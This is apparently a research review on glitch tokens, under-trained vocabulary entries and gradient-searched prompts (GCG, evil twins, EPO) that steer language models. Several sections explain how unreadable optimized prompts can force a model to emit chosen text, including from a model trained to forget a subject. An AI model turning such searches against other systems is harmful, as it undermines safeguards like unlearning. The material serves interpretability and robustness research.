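Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training, often from different text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A string that is very frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary gets its own token, even if the developers later leave that text out of the training data. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested this as a partial explanation, because many of their strings looked like scraps from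 online shops, game logs and Reddit. One reader found several of them together in a list of usernames. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suggests that the glitch token " davidjl" comes from davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together.

A string can also be common in the training data even though its token is rare. Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate products of its merges, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan". If " TheNitrome" nearly always occurs as part of " TheNitromeFan", the tokenizer uses the longer token and the model almost never receives the shorter one.

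How training treats an absent token depends on the model's design. A language model scores token i as the next token by uᵢ·h, where h is the model's final internal vector at that position and uᵢ is the token's output embedding. One training step with step size η changes uᵢ by

Δuᵢ = η(yᵢ − pᵢ)h,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, and yᵢ is 1 if that token did come next and 0 otherwise. For an absent token yᵢ is always 0, so every step moves its output embedding away from h. All absent tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction. Their input embeddings get no such updates, because these change only when the token occurs in the input. They stay where they started or, if training includes weight decay, shrink towards zero. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, for example, each step multiplies them by 0.99997, which leaves about 5 percent of their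 length after 100,000 steps.

GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, while GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, keeps them separate. This probably explains why Rumbelow and Watkins found the strange tokens close to the mean embedding in GPT-J but unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL. Google's Gemma 3 models, which also use the same embeddings for input and output, clearly show the common drift in the 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that these tokens' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.79 across four models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for tokens in use.

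### Finding under-trained tokens systematically

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned these traces of training into a detection method with three steps:

1. Go through the vocabulary and set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce, as well as fragments of characters, which cannot appear in a test prompt.
2. Rank the remaining tokens. If input and output embeddings are separate, rank them by the length of the input embedding, shortest first. If they are shared, rank them by their cosine distance from the average embedding of tokens known to be unused.
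3. Give the top 2 percent to the model in prompts that make it repeat a string, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1 percent or more.

They checked the ranking on OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they could get the number of times each token occurred in training. The rankings followed these counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. When they ran the third step on all 49,575 eligible tokens, it confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2 percent of the ranking, or 993 tokens, would have found 175 of these, or 92 percent.

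Typically 0.1 to 1 percent of a model's vocabulary was severely under-trained. Models that share a vocabulary offer a further test of the explanation.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens, of about 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX's | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the same dataset they used to train the model, and almost every token got enough training. OLMo reused that vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it had many more under-trained tokens. The models differ in other ways too, but a mismatch between vocabulary and training data would produce this pattern. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" also fits the pattern, since Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2 itself.

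Land and Bartolo could name the exact files behind tokens in StarCoder2, a code model whose developers published the data used to build its vocabulary. Several long tokens came from one document that repeats a pseudo-Latin string to show how long a Java variable name can be. A token for a Swiss German dialect came from a list of solutions to a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) later classified StarCoder2's under-trained tokens and found that 44 percent came from variable names or parts of them.

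Input optimization can find glitch tokens after all if it has a suitable objective. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask a model to repeat a token t and search for the t that makes its prediction most uncertain, as measured by the entropy

H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v | t) log p(v | t),

where v runs over the vocabulary. Gradients estimate the entropy of other tokens, but only for the 32 whose embeddings are nearest to the current one, where a straight-line estimate is most reliable. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that the method picked in each of ten models were glitch tokens, about 10 percent more than with the best earlier method. The search needs no assumption about where such tokens lie in embedding space. It also gives no reason for the model's uncertainty, so tracing a token to a gap in training still requires counts or the embedding indicators.

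### Glitch tokens in current models

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten models, including the recent Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. It counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and 12 to 20 percent of each vocabulary qualifies. In 2024, Land and Bartolo used a stricter test and confirmed 556 glitch tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4 percent of the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* counts 22,026 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, or 11,733 if only failures to repeat are included. Most of the difference must come from the change in test, so it does not show that the problem has grown since 2024. Many of the newly counted tokens are probably closer to "bsite" than to " SolidGoldMagikarp".

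Their repair method also tests what causes the failures. One model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts, but correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons. The repair gives the model the same text split into several ordinary tokens. Undoing the last merge of each glitch token repaired 38 to 44 percent of them in three models, and choosing the best split for each token repaired 85 percent on average across all ten. In those cases the model could handle the string, so the failure came from the token. Shorter tokens also make spelling and counting easier, which could explain some of the repairs, but the method still repaired 82 percent of the tokens that models had failed to repeat.

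Glitch tokens can also reveal what was in a model's training data. OpenAI does not disclose its training data, but its open-weight model GPT-oss uses the same vocabulary as GPT-5. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post, used the GPT-oss embeddings to pick out odd tokens and asked GPT-5 what they meant. GPT-5 could translate some phrases from Chinese adult websites but failed on others. A model receives a token as a single unit, without its characters, so a correct translation is good evidence that the phrase occurred in training. A reader objected that the length of an embedding reflects many factors besides how often a token occurred. This weakens conclusions from the embeddings alone, but not the evidence from the translations.

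### A learned association and a gap in training

"Nobody" pushes a model's answer towards contradiction, and the dataset explains why. The training data also explain why a model fails on the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", but they don't explain why it replies "distribute", and that reply is no evidence that the two words ever occurred together. Such replies also changed over time. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first said "Followers", and a couple of weeks later "406".

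Training on data in which "nobody" is no more common in contradictions than elsewhere would weaken the word's effect. A glitch token instead needs more training examples, or a tokenizer that no longer produces it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words that had left an unusually strong trace in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that these words, unlike glitch tokens, were over-represented in training.

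Triggers and glitch tokens also transfer between models for different reasons. The trigger "nobody" worked on models with different embeddings because they had all learned from SNLI. A glitch token can transfer only to a model with the same token in its vocabulary, which makes it useful for identifying a model's origins. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model, whose weights the company had not released, could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This was consistent with evidence from a leaked early version that the model was derived from Llama 2 70B.

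## Nonsense prompts that make a language model write ordinary text

A search can produce whole prompts that look like nonsense but make a model write a sensible answer, unlike trigger words and glitch tokens, which lead it into errors. One such prompt reads "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", apart from three Cyrillic letters. The chat model Vicuna-7B responds to it much as it does to "Describe the star formation process."

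Such prompts might work by exploiting patterns of language that models have learned and people overlook. They might also work because of a few readable words, with the other tokens left over from the search and contributing little. To test these explanations, researchers have deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens, and have measured the activations the prompts produce inside the model.

### Matching the outputs of a readable prompt

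The star-formation example comes from Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*. They started from a readable prompt p* and searched for another prompt p that makes the model write the same things. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p*‖p) = average over d of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)],

where d runs over documents that the model writes in response to p*. It is zero only if the two prompts give every document the same probability. The first term does not depend on p, so the search only has to maximize

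log P(d₁ | p) + … + log P(dₙ | p),

which is the GCG objective with n target texts instead of one. Melamed and colleagues used 100 documents per prompt. A prompt for a single target can lead to that exact string by any route, but a prompt that fits 100 different answers to a request has to convey something the answers share. They call the result an evil twin: "twin" because it has nearly the same effect as the original, and "evil" because nobody can read it.

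The researchers also gave the documents to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. For the star-formation prompt, GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3 from the original, compared with 4.4 for the twin. A typical document is therefore about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original (e^4.4), and about 12 million times less probable after the guess. These factors build up over the whole document, so if it is 100 tokens long, the twin lowers the probability of each token by only about 4 percent on average.

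The search did better when it started from GPT-4's guess than from arbitrary tokens. On 100 requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, searches that started from arbitrary tokens came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did in 54 percent of cases. Searches that started from the guess did so in 92 percent. Several published twins also share readable words with the guess. For example, the twin of "Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform" contains "data model for a driver on a", which also appears in the guess. This twin has the lowest divergence of the five main examples, 1.6.

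### Transfer to other models

Melamed and colleagues optimized 100 twins on Vicuna-7B, starting from GPT-4's guesses, and gave them to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 graded whether each response answered the original request. Gemini Pro earned the top grade for 75 of the twins, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36.

Vicuna-7B earned it for 71. Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna, which suggests that the twins don't depend on a peculiarity of Vicuna. The readable words probably explain the transfer. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil" and a garbled "ways", and a capable model can guess the request from those. Deleting the strange tokens and grading the new responses would show whether those tokens contribute to transfer.

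A second experiment started its searches from arbitrary tokens, so leftover words from a guess cannot explain its results. It used Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. Prompts optimized on the larger models transferred very well to smaller ones, but prompts from small models did worse on larger ones. The shared training data might explain the transfer, in which case the prompts rely partly on statistics that all the models learned.

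### Taking 208 prompts apart

Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such prompts token by token. They let Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia and discarded continuations that resembled the real text, since the model might have memorized those. For each remaining continuation, they ran GCG for up to 50 rounds to find ten tokens that make the model produce it exactly. They discarded failed searches, and their main analysis covers 208 successful prompts, so it doesn't show what the search usually returns.

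First they deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2 percent of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 46.6 percent of the deleted tokens but only 24.1 percent of the tokens that remained. Much of what makes the prompts look strange therefore doesn't affect the continuation.

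The prompts contain unnecessary tokens largely because GCG searches at a fixed length. If seven tokens would be enough but the researcher has asked for ten, GCG still has to fill the other three places. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues observed that longer prompts only contained more useless tokens, while fewer than ten tokens were usually not enough to find the target. The share of prompts they could shorten ranged from 27 percent for OLMo-7B-Instruct to 86 percent for Pythia-12B, so the 73.2 percent figure does not apply to such prompts in general.

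Ordinary prompts also contain redundant tokens. The original Wikipedia passages were about 39 tokens long, and deleting an average of 23.8 tokens left the continuation unchanged, though the shortened text often read like a telegram.

The prompt's last token was almost always necessary, and replacing it nearly always destroyed the continuation. The last token also fits the text that follows it. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimized prompts never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training data, but the pair that joins the prompt to the continuation is about as common there as a pair from ordinary text. One prompt ends in "they" and produces "attack the body's own tissues", and another ends in "deep intuitive" and produces "understanding of the human condition." The last token mattered even more in the natural prompts, so its importance reflects how the model continues text in general.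 Discarding failed searches may have strengthened the effect, since a prompt with an unsuitable last token would seldom have produced the target.

The researchers replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens and counted the replacements that left the continuation unchanged. The average was 303 but the median only 15, so a minority of tokens can be exchanged for hundreds of unrelated ones. These are fillers, which still cannot be deleted. Keywords have only a few working replacements, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". There is no sharp boundary between fillers and keywords.

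Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed the model's continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". But this was only a tendency. When a single word of the continuation changed, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the original token.

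The order of the tokens in these prompts matters. Shuffling all but the last token reduced the overlap with the original continuation to 0.06 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the shortened natural prompts in the same way reduced it to 0.03. Tokens that together form a word or short phrase probably have to stay next to each other.

People can partly tell which tokens matter. The tokens that the four researchers marked as important had a median of 2 acceptable replacements, compared with 15 for the other tokens. The researchers could see the continuation, so this does not show that anyone could predict what a prompt will do.

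Two differences in method may explain why the earlier evil-twins experiments seem to contradict the existence of fillers. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for "unknown", which changed the outputs more for the twins than for natural prompts. Their measure detects any shift in the probabilities, but a model that always picks the most probable token can write the same continuation despite small shifts. The placeholder is also an unusual input, whereas Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of ordinary tokens as replacements.

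### Which texts a search can reach

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) includes failed searches in its results, which gives a better idea of how often such prompts can be found. It used GCG to search for a prompt for each of 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news titles, company emails and a collection of toxic texts. Each search started from 20 exclamation marks and ran for 1,000 rounds. On Vicuna-7B, the search succeeded for 66 percent of the Wikipedia sentences but only 35 percent of the email sentences. On Llama 2 13B, the figures were 30 and 13 percent.

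The success rate depended strongly on the target. It was 91 percent on Vicuna-7B for texts of up to ten tokens, but below 20 percent for texts of more than 22 tokens. For strings of random tokens it was below 3 percent, which suggests that the search mostly leads the model to text that is already fairly probable.

The prompts also reflect associations that the model must have learned. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often include "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although these words never appear in the targets, and prompts for news titles sometimes include "news" or "title". One prompt mixes "wiki", "hen", "Road" and "Minnesota" with nonsense tokens, and it makes Llama 2 7B generate the statement that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota. On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens come from the target. The searches started from exclamation marks, so none of these words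 can be left over from the starting text.

Training a model to forget a subject also made the search for prompts less successful. Cherepanova and Zou wrote 60 target sentences about the Harry Potter books. The search succeeded for 66 percent of them on Llama 2 7B and for 36 percent on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books.

Failed prompts can also be informative, and an analysis of successful prompts alone leaves them out. In one case, the search was for a prompt that would make Vicuna-7B describe *Moskva* as the second and final album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The model instead attributed the album to a Russian post-hardcore band and went on to describe it. The prompt conveyed the kind of text and the topic but not the exact facts.

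Even the successful prompts were fragile. Removing one token at random broke more than 70 percent of them, which fits the finding that about a fifth of the tokens in the Pythia prompts were unnecessary. Removing all the punctuation broke 97 percent.

### Why the tokens are rare

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, a follow-up to *Prompts have evil twins* by some of the same researchers, compared optimized prompts with natural ones on 17 public models and a small model trained on children's stories. The researchers kept only prompts with a divergence of at most 10, which left 532 of 1,200 for one version of Qwen2.5. These results therefore also describe only successful searches.

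The optimized prompts used tokens that are rarer in the training data. They also used them more evenly, which the paper measures with the normalized entropy,

H / log K, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of token i among all the tokens in a set of prompts and K is the number of different tokens. It equals 1 if all K tokens are equally common. For Pythia-1.4B it was 0.93 for the optimized prompts and 0.80 for the natural ones. The children's-story model, whose tokens are whole words, gave 0.90 and 0.71.

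The paper suggests that rare tokens may be under-trained, like glitch tokens, and may therefore give the optimizer a stronger signal. It does not test this, and a simpler explanation is that chance plays a large part in which tokens GCG picks. In ordinary text, a few words such as "the" account for a large share of all tokens, but in a random draw from 50,000 tokens, each has the same small chance. A prompt of purely random tokens would therefore also have a high normalized entropy, and if nine tenths of the vocabulary is rare, about nine tenths of the prompt's tokens would be rare too.

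Measurements by Cherepanova and Zou suggest that much of this randomness survives the search. They estimated how uncertain each token in a prompt is given the one before it. The uncertainty was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the optimized prompts and 12.06 for natural ones, so the search moved the prompts only about a fifth of the way from random to natural.

Two other facts count against the suggestion. The severely under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found are far too small a share of a vocabulary to explain a general shift towards rare tokens. Melamed and colleagues also ran their search without about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, which did not occur in a collection of English text. The restricted search did at least as well, coming closer to the original prompts than the unrestricted search in 56 percent of cases. If under-trained tokens gave the optimizer an important advantage,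 banning so many unusual tokens should have made the results worse. This test used only Vicuna-7B and searches that started from GPT-4's guesses.

GCG's shortlist formula gives no clear reason to expect a stronger signal either. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, an under-trained token tends to have a short input embedding e′. If e′ is almost zero, the estimated effect of substituting it for a token with embedding e, (e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e, is about −eᵀ ∂L/∂e for any such token. The search would then choose under-trained tokens mainly where removing the old token helps, which would make them good filler but poor keywords. Comparing optimized prompts with random strings, and banning only the under-trained tokens, would test the suggestion directly.

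### Separate pathways inside the model

Geirhos and colleagues found that feature visualizations and photographs of the same class activate different units in most layers of GoogLeNet. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, had made a similar comparison for prompts. They asked two of Meta's OPT models for facts, such as the continent a place belongs to, using either readable templates or five tokens found by AutoPrompt, an older gradient search. One optimized template put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" between the place and the answer. The larger model, OPT-1.3b, answered correctly 28.8 percent of the time with readable templates and 46.1 percent with optimized ones.

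Kervadec and colleagues then compared which units in the feed-forward layers were active. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between templates of the same type, but only 13 to 26 between templates of different types. They conclude that optimized prompts follow a distinct pathway. They also looked for units typical of each type, and found that those typical of optimized prompts tended to respond to code fragments and special symbols. But only four units in each model met their criteria for prompts made of real tokens, so this is weak evidence about what the pathway does.

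The low overlap may have nothing to do with optimization. Templates with different words activate different units, and readable templates for the same fact are often paraphrases that share words. Five random tokens would be a useful comparison. If these activated the same units as the optimized templates, the pathway would be the model's general response to odd input.

As a control, Kervadec and colleagues repeated the searches on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The prompts they found had an accuracy of 0 percent in nearly all cases, so the search cannot supply the facts without a trained model. A second kind of prompt, made of freely adjustable embeddings instead of real tokens, could at best make the random networks give the most common answer to every question. Part of the high accuracy on the trained model may also come from prompts that favor the most common answer, and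 "Antarctica" in a template about continents looks like an example.

The sequel to the evil-twins paper tested whether the differences in activation matter. The researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer on the activations at the last token. It distinguished optimized from natural prompts with high accuracy, even from a few values. As expected, it did no better than chance at distinguishing two sets of natural prompts. It did hardly better at distinguishing natural from random prompts. This is odd because Cherepanova and Zou found that the last-layer activations of natural, optimized and random prompts form separate clusters in Llama 2 7B.

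The researchers then set the most distinctive values to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. This changed the predictions more than zeroing random values did, but in most layers it affected natural and optimized prompts about equally. If optimized prompts depended on a mechanism of their own, removing it should have changed their predictions more. The classifier therefore detects a real difference in the activations, but that difference does not appear to explain why the optimized prompts work. The researchers ablated one layer at a time, so they could have missed a pathway spread over several layers.

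### Texts built from their own shuffled words

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models can understand unreadable text in general, and that such text contains features that carry over between models and tasks. The title alludes to the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial perturbations of images contain useful patterns from the data.

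For a natural text S, they searched for an unreadable text x from which several models can recover S:

maximize over x: Σ over M and t of log P_M(S | x, t).

M runs over the models used in the search, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and t runs over tasks such as translating x into natural language. The search works like GCG but starts from the shuffled words of S with exclamation marks inserted at random.

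The optimized texts served as the background for ordinary questions. SynContextQA has 100 short texts about invented companies and people, so a model cannot answer from memory. SimGSM8K has 100 fairly simple arithmetic problems. The table gives the average share of correct answers, including for the shuffled text that the search started from.

| Test | Models | Natural text | Shuffled starting text | Optimized text |
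|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynContextQA | two used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| SynContextQA | five others | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| SimGSM8K | two used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| SimGSM8K | five others | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The five other models, which include GPT-4o, are the better test because the search could not adapt to them. On SynContextQA, they answered 80 percent of the questions correctly from the optimized text and 54 percent from the shuffled words the search started with. The starting text therefore accounts for about two thirds of the score on SynContextQA, and for half on the arithmetic problems in SimGSM8K. The search recovered 59 percent of the accuracy lost by shuffling on SynContextQA and 44 percent on SimGSM8K.

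Duan and colleagues also started the search from other tokens and banned the words of S as replacements, and they report much worse results. So the optimized texts work largely because they still contain words from the original. For example, the optimized version of "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." contains "algebra dinner" and fragments of code, but also "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms", "each" and the numbers 7, 5 and 14 in that order. A person asked for the total number of arms could probably also guess 7 × 5 + 14.

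The search still added 26 or 27 percentage points on models it had never used, which the initialization does not explain. The search may have added tokens with helpful meanings, including foreign words, or put some of the words back into a useful order. Removing exclamation marks may also have helped. Shuffling the optimized texts again would show how much depends on order, and a search that could only rearrange the original words would show how much the new tokens add. The gain fell to 18 points when the models received the text in one message and the question in the next. In that format, the five other models scored 0.33 on SimGSM8K with the shuffled text and 0.51 with the optimized text.

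To show that their texts contain more than keywords, Duan and colleagues also tested versions that kept only the most influential 30, 50 or 70 percent of each problem's tokens, in the original order. Even with 70 percent, four models solved only 12 to 25 percent of the problems, compared with 41 to 75 percent for the optimized texts. But deleting tokens can make a problem impossible to solve. For example, the 70 percent version of the starfish problem lacks the number 14. The shuffled text is the fairer baseline because it keeps every word.

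They also fine-tuned three base models on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with example answers, after replacing the instructions with optimized texts. On MixEval, a broad benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 when trained on the unreadable instructions, compared with 0.760 for natural instructions and 0.631 for empty ones. The unreadable instructions clearly taught the model something that the answers alone did not. For Llama-3-8B the three scores were 0.547, 0.557 and 0.516, so training with empty instructions was enough to reach most of its score. The other control used random tokens, not shuffled words, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the search from the effect of the words that remained after it.

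To explain how models read such texts, Duan and colleagues deleted single tokens and measured the change in the model's last layer. Deleting words from the original text changed it more than deleting other tokens, which agrees with the keywords that Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found. Duan and colleagues also argue that models restore the correct word order, because the internal representations for the natural and optimized texts become more similar as the model reads the question that follows. But the same question follows both texts, and reading identical words would make the representations more similar anyway.

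The parallel with images is weaker than the title suggests. In the images of Ilyas and colleagues, the hidden pattern contradicted the visible content, whereas in the optimized texts the readable words agree with the intended meaning. The closest equivalent is the search without the original words, which went badly. Prompts found by searching from exclamation marks contain no leftover words and still steer a model to one short sentence, but this is much easier than conveying an arithmetic problem to an unfamiliar model.

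### Newer tests and a missing prior

A limited search found no 2026 study that repeats the experiments of Duan and colleagues with stricter baselines. A related paper, *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), had GPT-3.5 summarize computer programs after shuffling all their tokens, which destroyed the programs' structure. GPT-3.5 still kept part of its summarization score, so shuffled words are evidently a strong baseline for code as well.

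*Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested gibberish that a language model wrote on request, with no gradient search. Placed before a task, the gibberish raised accuracy and steered models towards wrong answers at least as well as coherent but irrelevant text did. It failed to make models always choose option A, and the paper concludes that such a specific effect requires coherent language. The GCG results contradict this as a general rule, because they show that unreadable prompts can force a model to write an exact sentence. More likely, gibberish with a specific effect is rare and takes a stronger search to find.

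Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, respond to the evil-twins research by asking why the prompts are unreadable in the first place. Their answer is that the usual search leaves out the prior. For an answer a and a question q, they minimize

−log P(a | q) − log P(q),

which is the general objective with λ = 1, so the best q is the most probable question given the answer. They use this objective to sample questions with a Markov chain, which proposes small edits and accepts or rejects each one at random, with a bias towards better questions. The chain starts from a question written by a second model, which they trained to produce text backwards from an answer.

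In a test on 371 question-and-answer pairs with a small Llama model, the sampled questions were much more fluent than GCG's. The model gave the right answer a slightly lower probability after the sampled questions than after the real ones. When a language model judged which of four methods had produced the most plausible question, it chose the sampler 329 times.

The prior alone did not achieve this. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also added it to GCG, but from a random start the search still returned prompts like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for the answer "Roger Federer". Starting from the second model's question made the results far more fluent and brought GCG with the prior fairly close to the sampler. The 329 wins were against searches with random starts, while the sampler had the better start. So the prompts are unreadable partly because the objective does not reward fluency, and partly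 because GCG rarely turns random tokens into a fluent sentence even when the objective does.

Even a readable result can differ from the original question. For "who won the 2018 formula 1 french grand pix tournament", the sampler returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", and the model answered both with Sebastian Vettel.

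## Readable prompts optimized to activate a chosen neuron or feature

Fluency matters more when a prompt is optimized to activate a neuron than when it is optimized to make the model output an exact sentence. An unreadable prompt can still produce the sentence, but a prompt that activates a neuron is supposed to show a person what the neuron responds to.

### Mixtures of tokens

The first attempts to carry feature visualization over to text kept gradient ascent and made the input continuous. Each position in the prompt held a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, in which token v had the weight

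wᵥ = e^(sᵥ/T) / Σᵤ e^(sᵤ/T).

The search adjusts the scores s, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. The temperature T starts high, so that many tokens share the weight, and falls until one token has nearly all of it. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) used a version of this method called Gumbel-softmax to find short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than those found by searching a corpus.

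The method worked less well on BERT, a larger language model that Google published in 2018. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. The search often ended with a lower activation than the original sentence had. To find out why, they let the search change only one word. In one case, "hands" activated the neuron more than any other word in the vocabulary, but it had a low weight in the mixture and dropped out as the temperature fell. That left the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly.

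A mixture of tokens can activate a neuron even if no token in it does so on its own. For example, if two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their equal mixture is (0, 0), which may not be close to any real token's embedding. Bäuerle and Wexler also found a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Gradient ascent has little gradient to follow towards such an isolated peak.

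### A population of prompts

Thompson and colleagues therefore kept to real tokens and extended GCG, the search that swaps one token at a time. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a prompt t of n tokens that maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λC(t), where C(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Here f(t) is the activation, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. C is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for fluent text, and e^C is its perplexity.

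The right weight λ depends on the neuron, because activations come on different scales. EPO therefore uses eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Make 32 altered copies of each prompt by swapping one token, with gradients supplying the shortlist of replacements.
3. For each of the eight weights, keep whichever of the 256 copies has the highest L.
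4. Every 30 rounds, choose a weight at random, keep only the best prompt for that weight, and rebuild the population from it.
5. Stop after 300 rounds.

The restarts help the search escape poor local peaks. The result is a series of prompts with different trade-offs between activation and fluency, and the researcher chooses among them afterwards. For instance, one neuron's activation was 7.34 on a prompt with a cross-entropy of 3.48, and 10.13 on a prompt with a cross-entropy of 7.68. The second prompt has the higher L if λ is below 0.66, and the first does if λ is above that. A search with a single fixed value of λ would have favoured one prompt and discarded the other.

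In one test, f was Pythia-12B's raw score for "dog" minus its highest raw score for any other token. When f is positive, "dog" is the model's most likely next token.

| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
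| canine reading Bh triv (…) The | 4.62 | 18,840 |

Ordinary 12-token passages have an average perplexity of about 40, and a perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above the average in cross-entropy, so the first two prompts are within the normal range. Changing "a" to "your" made "dog" about 13 times as probable relative to its strongest competitor, which makes sense because people often write "your dog". As the penalty weakens, the sentence about animals ("animaux" in French) is replaced by the word "canine" surrounded by fragments. The last prompt gains little over the third but is far less fluent. Thompson and colleagues had banned all tokens containing "dog" because the search otherwise often repeated the word, so the word's absence from the prompts is not evidence about the model.

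### The "example" neuron

The paper studies neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B most closely. The prompts that activate it most contain phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responds to misspellings such as "Exsample" and "exmaple", and "i.e. for example" activates it more strongly than the usual phrases do.

For comparison, Thompson and colleagues took the 64 strongest dataset examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for short passages, the optimized prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples did. The dataset examples would have been enough to suggest the general idea of an "example" neuron, but they lacked the rare triggers and the combinations, which are useful clues to the mechanism. If two phrases together activate the neuron more than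 either does alone, it may add signals from separate detectors for "example" and "i.e.". Removing each phrase in turn and tracing which earlier units change would test this.

The label "example neuron" fits only the neuron's highest activations. Many unrelated prompts activate it up to about 5, and phrases about examples dominate only above that level. Its highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A researcher who had only the run that ended at 2.4 could have given the neuron an entirely different label.

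Similarity among prompts from a single run is also weaker evidence of what a neuron responds to than it seems. For a neuron in layer 12, all seven prompts along the trade-off contain "escaped" and end in "un", from "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" to "TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un". But each restart keeps only one prompt, so most of the seven probably descend from the same one. Agreement between runs with different random seeds would be much better evidence. For some neurons, even the strongest prompts have no clear theme. Neuron 1000 in layer 3, for example, responded to "nodal" and "modules", to list numbers such as "1:", and to "depending".

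### What the fluency model adds

The model that measures fluency can differ from the model under study, as long as both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B for both purposes, but they report that larger fluency models produce prompts that are easier for people to understand.

The fluency model can add words to the prompt because they fit the sentence, even if they have no effect on the neuron, just as an image generator can add grass to a picture of a lawn mower. Suppose that replacing one word in a 12-token prompt raises that word's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The cross-entropy then falls by log(1,000)/12, or about 0.58. At λ = 1 the search will accept the new word even if it lowers the activation by up to 0.58, and at λ = 10 by up to 5.8.

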